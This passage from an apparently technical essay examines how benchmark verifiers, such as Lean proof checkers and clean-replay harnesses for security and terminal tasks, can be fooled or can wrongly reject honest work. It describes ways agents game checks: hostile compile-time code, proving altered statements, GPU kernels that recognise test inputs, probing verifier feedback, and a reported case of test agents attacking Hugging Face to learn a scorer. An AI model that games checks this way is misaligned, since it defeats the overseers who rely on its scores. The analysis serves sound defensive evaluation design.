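| Run hostile code during compilation | Compilation takes place in a separate container (*OEIS Open*) or a sandbox (*FrontierMath Erdős*), away from the verdict |
| Prove a different statement | The statement must be identical to the operator's copy |
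| Redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial | The definitions behind the statement must be identical too |
| Assume the result | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Add a theorem without the kernel's approval | The checker replays the submission through the kernel |

Let *S* be the operator's statement together with the definitions it depends on, and *A* the set of permitted axioms. The checker accepts the submission *a* if and only if

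statement(*a*) = *S*, axioms(*a*) ⊆ *A*, and the kernel accepts every declaration in *a*.

The axiom rule also excludes some proofs from honest agents. Lean can settle a long calculation quickly by running compiled code, but the reader must then trust the compiler instead of the kernel. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so both checkers reject the proof. An honest agent has to supply a proof that the kernel can check, which can take much longer.

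LeanEval, another benchmark that uses Comparator, has the kind of output specification that terminal tasks need. According to its Reservoir page, the solver controls one submission file and a folder of helper files. The statement, the build settings and the file that connects the submission to Comparator are on the trusted side. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* similarly rebuilds each student's homework answer in a sandbox before replaying it.

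### When two checkers disagree

SafeVerify accepted proofs or disproofs from Claude Opus 4.8 for 147 of the 492 OEIS conjectures, or 30%. As a cross-check, Adamczewski ran all of the model's submissions through Comparator, which confirmed 144:

147 − 5 + 2 = 144.

The five lost solves were for conjectures whose Lean versions had what Adamczewski calls an "unusual defect". The two extra solves were valid proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it reached its resource limits. The score falls by less than a percentage point, but the five lost solves make up 3.4% of SafeVerify's acceptances. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions.

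The two timed-out proofs show that hardware and time limits can still affect a formal verdict. A timeout isn't evidence that the proof is wrong, so an operator should record it as undecided and try again with a higher limit.

Xin and colleagues measured how long strict checking takes on 1,000 requests to AXLE, their company's service. AXLE checks the statement and the axioms but doesn't replay the proof, which makes it much faster.

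| Checker | Median time | Requests with no verdict after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 0 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 1 |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 62 |

Comparator probably missed few valid proofs when it timed out on 62 requests. AXLE and Comparator agreed on the other 938 requests, and both accepted 58 of them. The comparison with SafeVerify implies that AXLE accepted at most one of the 62 that timed out.

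SafeVerify disagreed with AXLE on seven of 999 requests. Most of the submissions were wrong and AXLE accepted only 58, so SafeVerify rejected 12% of the proofs that AXLE accepted. It rejected them because Lean adds the name of the surrounding file to a private helper's internal name, so the same helper had different names in the two compiled files and SafeVerify reported it as missing. Comparator accepted these proofs.

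The stricter tools found no cases among the 1,000 ordinary requests that had fooled AXLE, although Xin and colleagues could construct examples that would. This is limited reassurance for anyone who trains a model against the fast checker, because training rewards any proof that passes, valid or not.

### The parts that both checkers trust

SafeVerify and Comparator both use Lean's official kernel by default, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bug in that kernel. Comparator can also run a second kernel, nanoda, which a different team wrote in a different programming language, so that an invalid proof would have to pass both kernels.

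Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean kernels, tests 36 kernels on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel judged every proof correctly. Nanoda rejected every invalid proof and accepted 148 of the valid ones. Nine other kernels accepted at least one invalid proof, so an operator who adds a second kernel should choose it carefully. These tests can't show that the official kernel is free of bugs, since they cover only problems that somebody thought to include.

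The operator also has to trust Lean's logic, Comparator's code, the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware beneath it. Comparator's guarantee holds only if nobody has already compiled the agent's file on the checking machine. Otherwise, hostile code in the file could have changed the operator's statement, and Comparator would compare the proof with the wrong text.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

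Rechecking a proof cannot correct a formal statement that differs from what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to state that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all integers, but uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives. Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. An agent can correctly disprove this formal statement even though the intended claim is true, and the disproof will pass every safeguard in the table.

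Adamczewski expects at least some of the OEIS conjectures to have errors of this kind. An AI agent translated them into Lean, and Adamczewski used the translations without further review. The risk is lower than in other fields because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations. The team that made the translations reviewed the 44 conjectures its own system had solved and found no errors. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6.6% among solved conjectures.

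Wrong statements are likely to be easier to settle than the real conjectures, so they can be overrepresented among the successes. If ten of the 492 statements were wrong and Opus 4.8 settled all ten, they would make up 2% of the benchmark but 7% of the model's 147 solves.

Adamczewski and Bloom were more careful with the Erdős problems. They took 50 of the 68 Lean statements from a public library of formalized open problems, and Bloom chose the best version when the library had several. They generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed each one.

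Even an expert may have to choose between several reasonable readings of a problem. Erdős problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with more than one definition. An earlier AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another. A third version remains open.

Questions that ask for a value are also hard to state safely. Suppose the operator writes "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___" and expects the agent to fill the blank with "true" or "false". The agent could write "the Riemann hypothesis" instead, and the statement would be trivially correct. Comparator's documentation warns that somebody has to review every such answer. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the problem for a question that asks how few colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known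 to be 5, 6 or 7, so they replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number, which the agent could prove or disprove.

This comparison is possible because the benchmark's designers wrote a trusted statement in advance. When someone announces an AI-written proof of an open problem, the AI may have written the statement too. Rute (2025) warned in December that contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem could make a proof look believable, because anything follows from a contradiction. He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

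### Correct arguments that fail the check

A model may find a correct argument and still fail because it can't express the argument in Lean. The argument may be laborious to write out, or it may depend on a well-known theorem that Mathlib lacks. A human mathematician would cite that theorem, but the agent has to prove it from scratch, which may take more work than the new argument.

This makes low scores on *FrontierMath Erdős* hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four settled none. The results don't show how often a model had the right idea but couldn't formalize it. Adamczewski and Bloom say the scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

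Some valuable results also get no credit in this format. A mathematician might show that a conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Colleagues would often consider the question settled for now, but the checker accepts only a proof of the original conjecture or its negation.

Comparator lets the operator choose which axioms a proof may use, so an operator could permit an established theorem as an extra axiom. This would help an agent whose argument needs a result that Mathlib lacks. But if the operator states the theorem incorrectly, the agent may be able to prove almost anything from it. Rute thinks such axioms can be appropriate when a prior result is too hard to verify in Lean, but that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

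The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare with their own, lets AI systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions on ten problems, and seven of the problems had at least one submission that passed. The referees could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a proof with a small flaw. However, their judgements are partly subjective, and experts have to repeat the work for every new system.

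## What clean replay misses, and what it costs

A replay verifier rejects any submission that doesn't produce the required signal from the clean snapshot, even if the agent found a real flaw or wrote a working program. A mathematician reviewing a proof, by contrast, can accept a small gap or ask for a revision. The last column of the table gives examples of real successes that each kind of replay can miss.

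| Case | What crosses over | What starts clean | Success signal | What remains trusted | Real successes it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (RECEIPT) | Attacker script, victim address, list of victim actions | Website, database, privileged passwords | Script in the victim's browser reports a new token | Choice of roles, snapshot, browser, containers | Attacks that need an unlisted action, a different browser or a long history on the site |
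| Memory-safety bugs (CyberGym) | One input file | Program under test | Crash before the patch but not after it | Sanitizer, choice of patch, container | Crashes that need several inputs or happen only sometimes |
| Smart contracts (EVMbench) | List of transactions | Local test blockchain | Funds leave the target contract | Blockchain software, starting balances, secrecy of the owner's key | Attacks that need precise timing or several blockchains |
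| Terminal tasks | Files on the output specification | Files and running programs | Tests pass | Tests, output specification, container | Solutions that rely on an unlisted file, an installed package or a running service |
| GPU kernels | Source file | Container, plus new input for every call | Correct output at sufficient speed | Reference program, external timer, GPU | Kernels that are fast only on another GPU or that need a blocked loading method |
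| Research code (PaperBench) | Code and a script that runs it | Virtual machine | A model's grade of the code and the rerun's results | Judging model, grading criteria | Experiments that exceed the time limit or depend on the random seed |
| Formal proofs (OEIS Open) | Lean source text | Lean, its library and the checker | Kernel accepts a proof of the operator's statement | Kernel, checker, containers, wording of the statement | Arguments the agent can't formalize, and proofs that take too long to check |

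A small submission is easier to secure, but it can hold less of what a real success depends on. Formal proofs largely avoid this conflict because a complete proof fits in its source text. A running server doesn't fit in a few files, and neither do the months of other users' activity that some web attacks rely on.

### Successes that need earlier state

Software developers have the same problem with automated tests. When tests run one after another in the same process, one test can leave behind a change that alters the result of the next. *Order-dependent* tests pass in one order and fail in another. According to *Reduction of Test Re-runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025), such a test is a "victim" if it passes alone but fails after another test has changed something it relies on, and "brittle" if it passes only after another test has set something up.

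Clean replay lets correct work pass when leftover state had made it fail. For example, some honest SWE-Bench Pro solutions failed only because old compiled files were still on the agent's machine. But clean replay also rejects every brittle success, meaning one that depends on leftover state, whether or not the flaw is real. The verifier was right to reject the success that depended on a harmful note the agent had planted in the database. The Suricata crash was also brittle because it needed three earlier inputs, but a real vulnerability can behave the same way.

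Bell, Melski and colleagues (2015) found 70 victims in 20 open-source Java projects in *Vroom*. They also describe how leftover state helped hide a fault in Apache Commons CLI, a library that reads command-line options. The fault occurred only with the default value of a stored setting. Some tests changed that setting and didn't change it back, so the later tests that should have caught the fault passed. Developers took four years to resolve the fault, but would have detected it immediately if they had isolated their tests.

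Resetting too rarely leaves some of these dependencies in place. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) found 55 order-dependent tests, of which 52 involved dependencies between individual tests and three involved blocks of tests within the same suite. None involved different suites, so a reset between suites would have removed none of them. Similarly, an operator should restore the clean snapshot before every submission, not just once for each agent, because a failed submission can leave behind changes that help the next one succeed.

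These counts don't measure how many real exploits are brittle. The share could be higher than among ordinary tests, because developers try to make tests independent, while an attacker may need several steps that build on each other.

RECEIPT accepts attacks of this kind if the attacker script can create the necessary state through the website. That works for a few posts or accounts. But suppose the note site moves notes to an archive after a year, and only the archive page displays them unsafely. The attacker script can save a harmful note, but it can't wait a year. The agent could test the archive by changing a date in the exploration database. RECEIPT would correctly discard that change, but the agent would then have no quick way to demonstrate the flaw.

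### Attacks that don't fit the form

Clean replay also misses real successes that the submission format can't express. For example, if a flaw appears only when the victim drags a file onto the page, and RECEIPT's list of victim actions doesn't include dragging, the agent can't submit a working attack.

The order of events can cause similar trouble, because RECEIPT runs the attacker script and then sends the victim to the page. An attack on a chat program might require the victim to send a message, the attacker to reply, and the victim to open the reply. This exchange probably wouldn't fit RECEIPT's three-part submission, although each step is an ordinary use of the website.

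In terminal tasks, the equivalent mistake is an output specification that leaves out a file, as with the image classifier's helper program. It's hard to tell how often separation causes such losses. Zeng and colleagues started with 241 SETA tasks and kept the 155 that passed checks with the reference solution after separation and that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve. They don't say how many of the other 86 failed because of separation. Some may have had faulty reference solutions, and others may have been too hard for Luna.

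Claude Opus 5's honest attempts at the 155 remaining tasks passed 95.3% of the time before separation and 96.3% after it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. These small changes are reassuring about those tasks, but they don't measure how many tasks separation broke, because the researchers had already removed any task that failed the checks.

A verifier can also run out of time or memory, as SafeVerify did on two valid proofs. Adamczewski gives agents a tool that reports how much time and money they have left. An operator could report the verifier's limits too, so that an agent can simplify a proof that would take too long to check. An agent that doesn't know these limits may spend its whole budget on a working solution that can't pass.

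Finally, the operator may define the attacker too narrowly. Suppose the threat model gives the attacker no account. On a site with open registration, the attacker script can still create one during the replay. But on a company wiki where an administrator creates the accounts, RECEIPT would reject an attack that any employee could carry out. The operator could replay the attack with several pairs of roles and record the least privileged attacker who succeeds. Lyu and colleagues already label each confirmed finding with its roles, such as ordinary user to administrator, to help maintainers judge it. But testing four pairs of roles would require four times as many runs for every submission, and someone would still have to decide which pairs count as attacks.

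### When one replay isn't enough

Some real attacks succeed only by chance. For example, a shop might let a customer spend the same voucher twice if two requests arrive at almost the same moment. An attacker can retry until the timing works, so a single failed replay is weak evidence that the shop is safe.

Let *p* be the chance that a submission succeeds in one replay. If the verifier runs *n* independent replays and requires at least *k* successes, then

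P(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p^i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* replays succeed. Suppose the voucher attack works 30% of the time. A single replay misses it 70% of the time, but if we run ten replays and require only one success, we miss it 0.7^10 ≈ 2.8% of the time.

Repetition also gives worthless submissions more chances. If a worthless submission passes a single replay by accident 1% of the time, the rule of one success in ten accepts it 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of the time. Requiring two successes in ten cuts this to 0.4%, but detection of the real attack falls from 97.2% to 85.1%. The operator can recover most of that loss by paying for more replays:

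| Rule | Accepts a real attack that works 30% of the time | Accepts a worthless submission that passes 1% of the time | Accepts at least one of 50 such worthless submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 replay | 30.0% | 1.0% | 39.5% |
| 1 success in 10 replays | 97.2% | 9.6% | 99.3% |
| 2 successes in 10 replays | 85.1% | 0.4% | 19.2% |
| 3 successes in 20 replays | 96.5% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

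The last column matters because an agent can keep submitting. If the verifier replays each submission once, 50 worthless submissions have a 39.5% chance of at least one accidental pass. If it replays each one ten times and requires only one success, an accidental pass is almost certain. An operator should therefore choose the rule with the whole run in mind, and limit submissions or require more successes when an agent makes many attempts.

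The right rule also depends on the success signal. RECEIPT's token makes an accidental pass extremely unlikely, so one success in ten would be a reasonable rule for an attack that depends on timing. A slow database response is much weaker evidence, so the operator should require several successes in that case.

CyberGym's two-version test needs a different rule. An input that triggers an unrelated bug might crash the program half the time, both before and after the patch. With a single pair of runs, the test would wrongly accept this input if the old version crashed and the new one didn't, which would happen 25% of the time. Accepting any success in ten pairs would raise the chance of wrongly accepting it to 94%.

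The verifier should instead run each version ten times and require at least one crash before the patch and none after it. This rule accepts the unrelated input only about 0.1% of the time. If an input triggers the intended flaw half the time and never crashes the patched version, the rule accepts it 99.9% of the time.

These figures assume that the replays are independent. If the verification machine is overloaded, an attack that depends on timing may fail every time for the same reason, and ten replays may be little better than one. Repetition doesn't help with missing state either, because every replay starts from the same snapshot. But ten failures in a row don't prove that state is missing, since an attack with a success rate as high as about 26% could plausibly fail ten times. If the attack is also run several times in the exploration environment, and works every time there but never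 from the clean snapshot, missing state is a likely explanation.

A deliberate hack that works every time passes under every rule in the table. Repeated replay filters out lucky passes, but it can't correct a verifier that checks the wrong thing. For example, a GPU kernel that passes by recognizing the test's inputs will pass every replay.

### The price of a fresh start

Software developers have measured the overhead of isolation on a smaller scale. *Debugging the Performance of Maven's Test Isolation* (Nie, Celik and colleagues, 2020) describes a range of options. The strictest gives every test a new virtual machine, and the one with the least overhead runs all the tests in a single process. A common compromise is to start a new process for each test.

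Many large projects accept the overhead of this compromise. Bell and colleagues examined the test scripts of 591 Java projects, counting each class of related tests as one test. They found that 41% of the projects ran each test in its own process, as did 81% of the 47 projects with more than 1,000 tests.

Across the 20 projects measured, running the tests in separate processes took an average of 618% longer than running them in one process. At that rate, a one-minute run would take about seven minutes. The highest overhead was 4,153%.

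The percentages are this large because many of the tests are very short, and restarting Java usually takes one or two seconds however brief the test. Nie and colleagues measured this fixed delay with 100 tests that each did nothing for 250 milliseconds. Isolation added 259 milliseconds per test with Ant, 412 with Gradle and 596 with Maven, three programs that build and test Java software. An extra 596 milliseconds more than triples the length of a 250-millisecond test, but adds only about 0.1% to a ten-minute replay.

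Starting a website takes longer than starting Java, but agents also work for longer. RECEIPT's agent had up to five hours per target. If each replay took one minute, to pick a figure for illustration, one replay would use 0.3% of that time and 100 would use a third. The number of submissions therefore matters more than the time each replay takes. This fits the results of Atinafu and Cohen, where blocking access to the held-out data alone added only a few percent to the running time, but trusted scoring caused a much larger slowdown when agents triggered it repeatedly.

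Repeated replay can require many runs, most of them on bad submissions. Under the rule of two successes in ten, the verifier can stop after the second success, or after nine failures in a row. An attack that works every time needs only two replays, and one that works 30% of the time needs about six on average. A worthless submission usually needs nine. If 20 of 100 submissions are real attacks that work 30% of the time and the rest are worthless, the verifier would run roughly 850 replays, compared with 100 if it replayed each submission once.

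It is worth looking for wasted time before weakening the isolation. Nie and colleagues traced about 350 milliseconds of Maven's overhead per test to a fault in how its processes communicated. Maven's developers adopted their fix, so tests could run faster without sharing more state.

Bell and colleagues' program, VMVM, resets only the parts of Java's memory that an earlier test changed and the next test might read, instead of starting a new process for every test. This reduced total build time by an average of 47%, close to the 56% that removing isolation altogether would have saved. However, VMVM doesn't reset files or databases. An AI agent could deliberately submit a proof of concept that changes something a partial reset misses, so discarding the whole container after each replay is safer.

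Running several replays at once saves time but can cause new false rejections. When Bell and colleagues ran up to eight tests at a time on one machine, tests failed incorrectly in five of the 20 projects, even though each test had its own process. Some tests tried to use the same network port. Others shared a temporary folder, which the first test to finish deleted while another was still using it. The researchers solved this by giving each parallel worker its own virtual machine, with separate files and network connections.

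### Ways to recover real successes

To test flaws that depend on a long history, the operator can start from a snapshot that already contains one. The note site's snapshot could include old accounts, thousands of notes and a full archive, so that the agent could attack the archive without waiting a year. But unrealistic contents could cause a false acceptance, just as a leftover test page could. The agent can suggest what to add, but someone else should check that the state could arise in normal use and build it without the agent's files.

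When an attacker could create the state quickly, the agent should include the necessary steps in the submission. This keeps the snapshot simple and shows maintainers how to reproduce the whole attack, but it makes the replay longer and less reliable. If each of 20 steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 82% of the time.

Some findings will still fail on replay, and the operator can put the most promising ones in a second queue, as with crashes that don't recur. The queue should record the reason each one failed, such as a timeout, a missing file or a signal that never appeared, because each reason needs a different response.

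A finding in this queue shouldn't count towards a score or a training reward until the verifier confirms it. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit for claims that fail the replay, which clean replay was meant to prevent. Reviewing the queue could also take a lot of work. In RECEIPT's ablation, adding the fresh copy reduced false reports by 47, so reviewers might have to read many planted or mistaken findings to recover one real flaw.

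Waiting time is easier to reduce. RECEIPT keeps a pool of ready-made website copies, so submissions don't have to wait for one, and each replay still gets a copy that no submission has touched. However, idle copies use memory, and a copy that sits too long may have expired logins or have run scheduled jobs. The operator should replace old copies even if nobody has used them.

Checking a verifier for false rejections also costs money, but the amounts can be small. Zeng and colleagues' repair loop cost an average of $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task. It cost $0.95 without the replays of stored solutions and $0.80 without the new honest attempts. Removing all the checks on repairs raised the cost to $2.08, perhaps because the loop ran longer. These figures exclude some model use, including the calls that review each repair, so they understate the cost of the full set of checks.

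### What a rejection message gives away

RECEIPT's feedback helps an honest agent because a refusal alone could mean that the login failed, the victim opened the wrong page, or the website removed the harmful code. Without feedback, the agent might abandon a real flaw over a small mistake in its script. Feedback similarly helped Zeng and colleagues' repairer when it learned which file was missing from the image-classifier task. Lyu and colleagues didn't test RECEIPT without feedback, so it is unclear how many of its findings depended on it.

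The same messages can help an agent attack the verifier. In Zeng and colleagues' repair loop, the attacking model receives the verifier's output and a summary of each failed attempt in the current round. This helps an operator who wants to find weaknesses, but an agent under evaluation could learn from the same information. Opus 5's attacks on the separated Terminal-Bench tasks succeeded about three times as often when it could read the tests, and detailed messages could gradually reveal part of what those tests contain.

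Suppose the correct answer to a task is a secret six-digit number. If the verifier replies only "pass" or "fail", an agent that guesses may need up to a million attempts. If each reply also gives the number of correct digits at the start of the guess, the agent can find the digits one at a time in at most 60 attempts, even if every replay runs in a clean environment.

Messages should therefore describe what went wrong with the agent's work, such as an error in its script, a failed login or a file its program couldn't find. They shouldn't include expected answers, names of hidden tests or details of how the verifier reached its decision. The boundary isn't always clear, since even reporting a missing file reveals something about the output specification. Limiting the number of submissions reduces how much an agent can learn from many small clues.

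The operator can keep a more detailed diagnosis private. When a new honest attempt failed on a repaired task, Zeng and colleagues could give another model the test code and ask it to solve the task legitimately. If that model succeeded, the tests might require something the instructions didn't mention. The result went only to the repairer and didn't count as a successful attempt. A web-security team could similarly keep the full replay log for human reviewers and send the agent only a short message.

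Withholding details from messages doesn't help if an agent can learn them elsewhere. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked. This is evidence that the agent and verifier have to be kept separate across every system the agent might reach, not only in the container.
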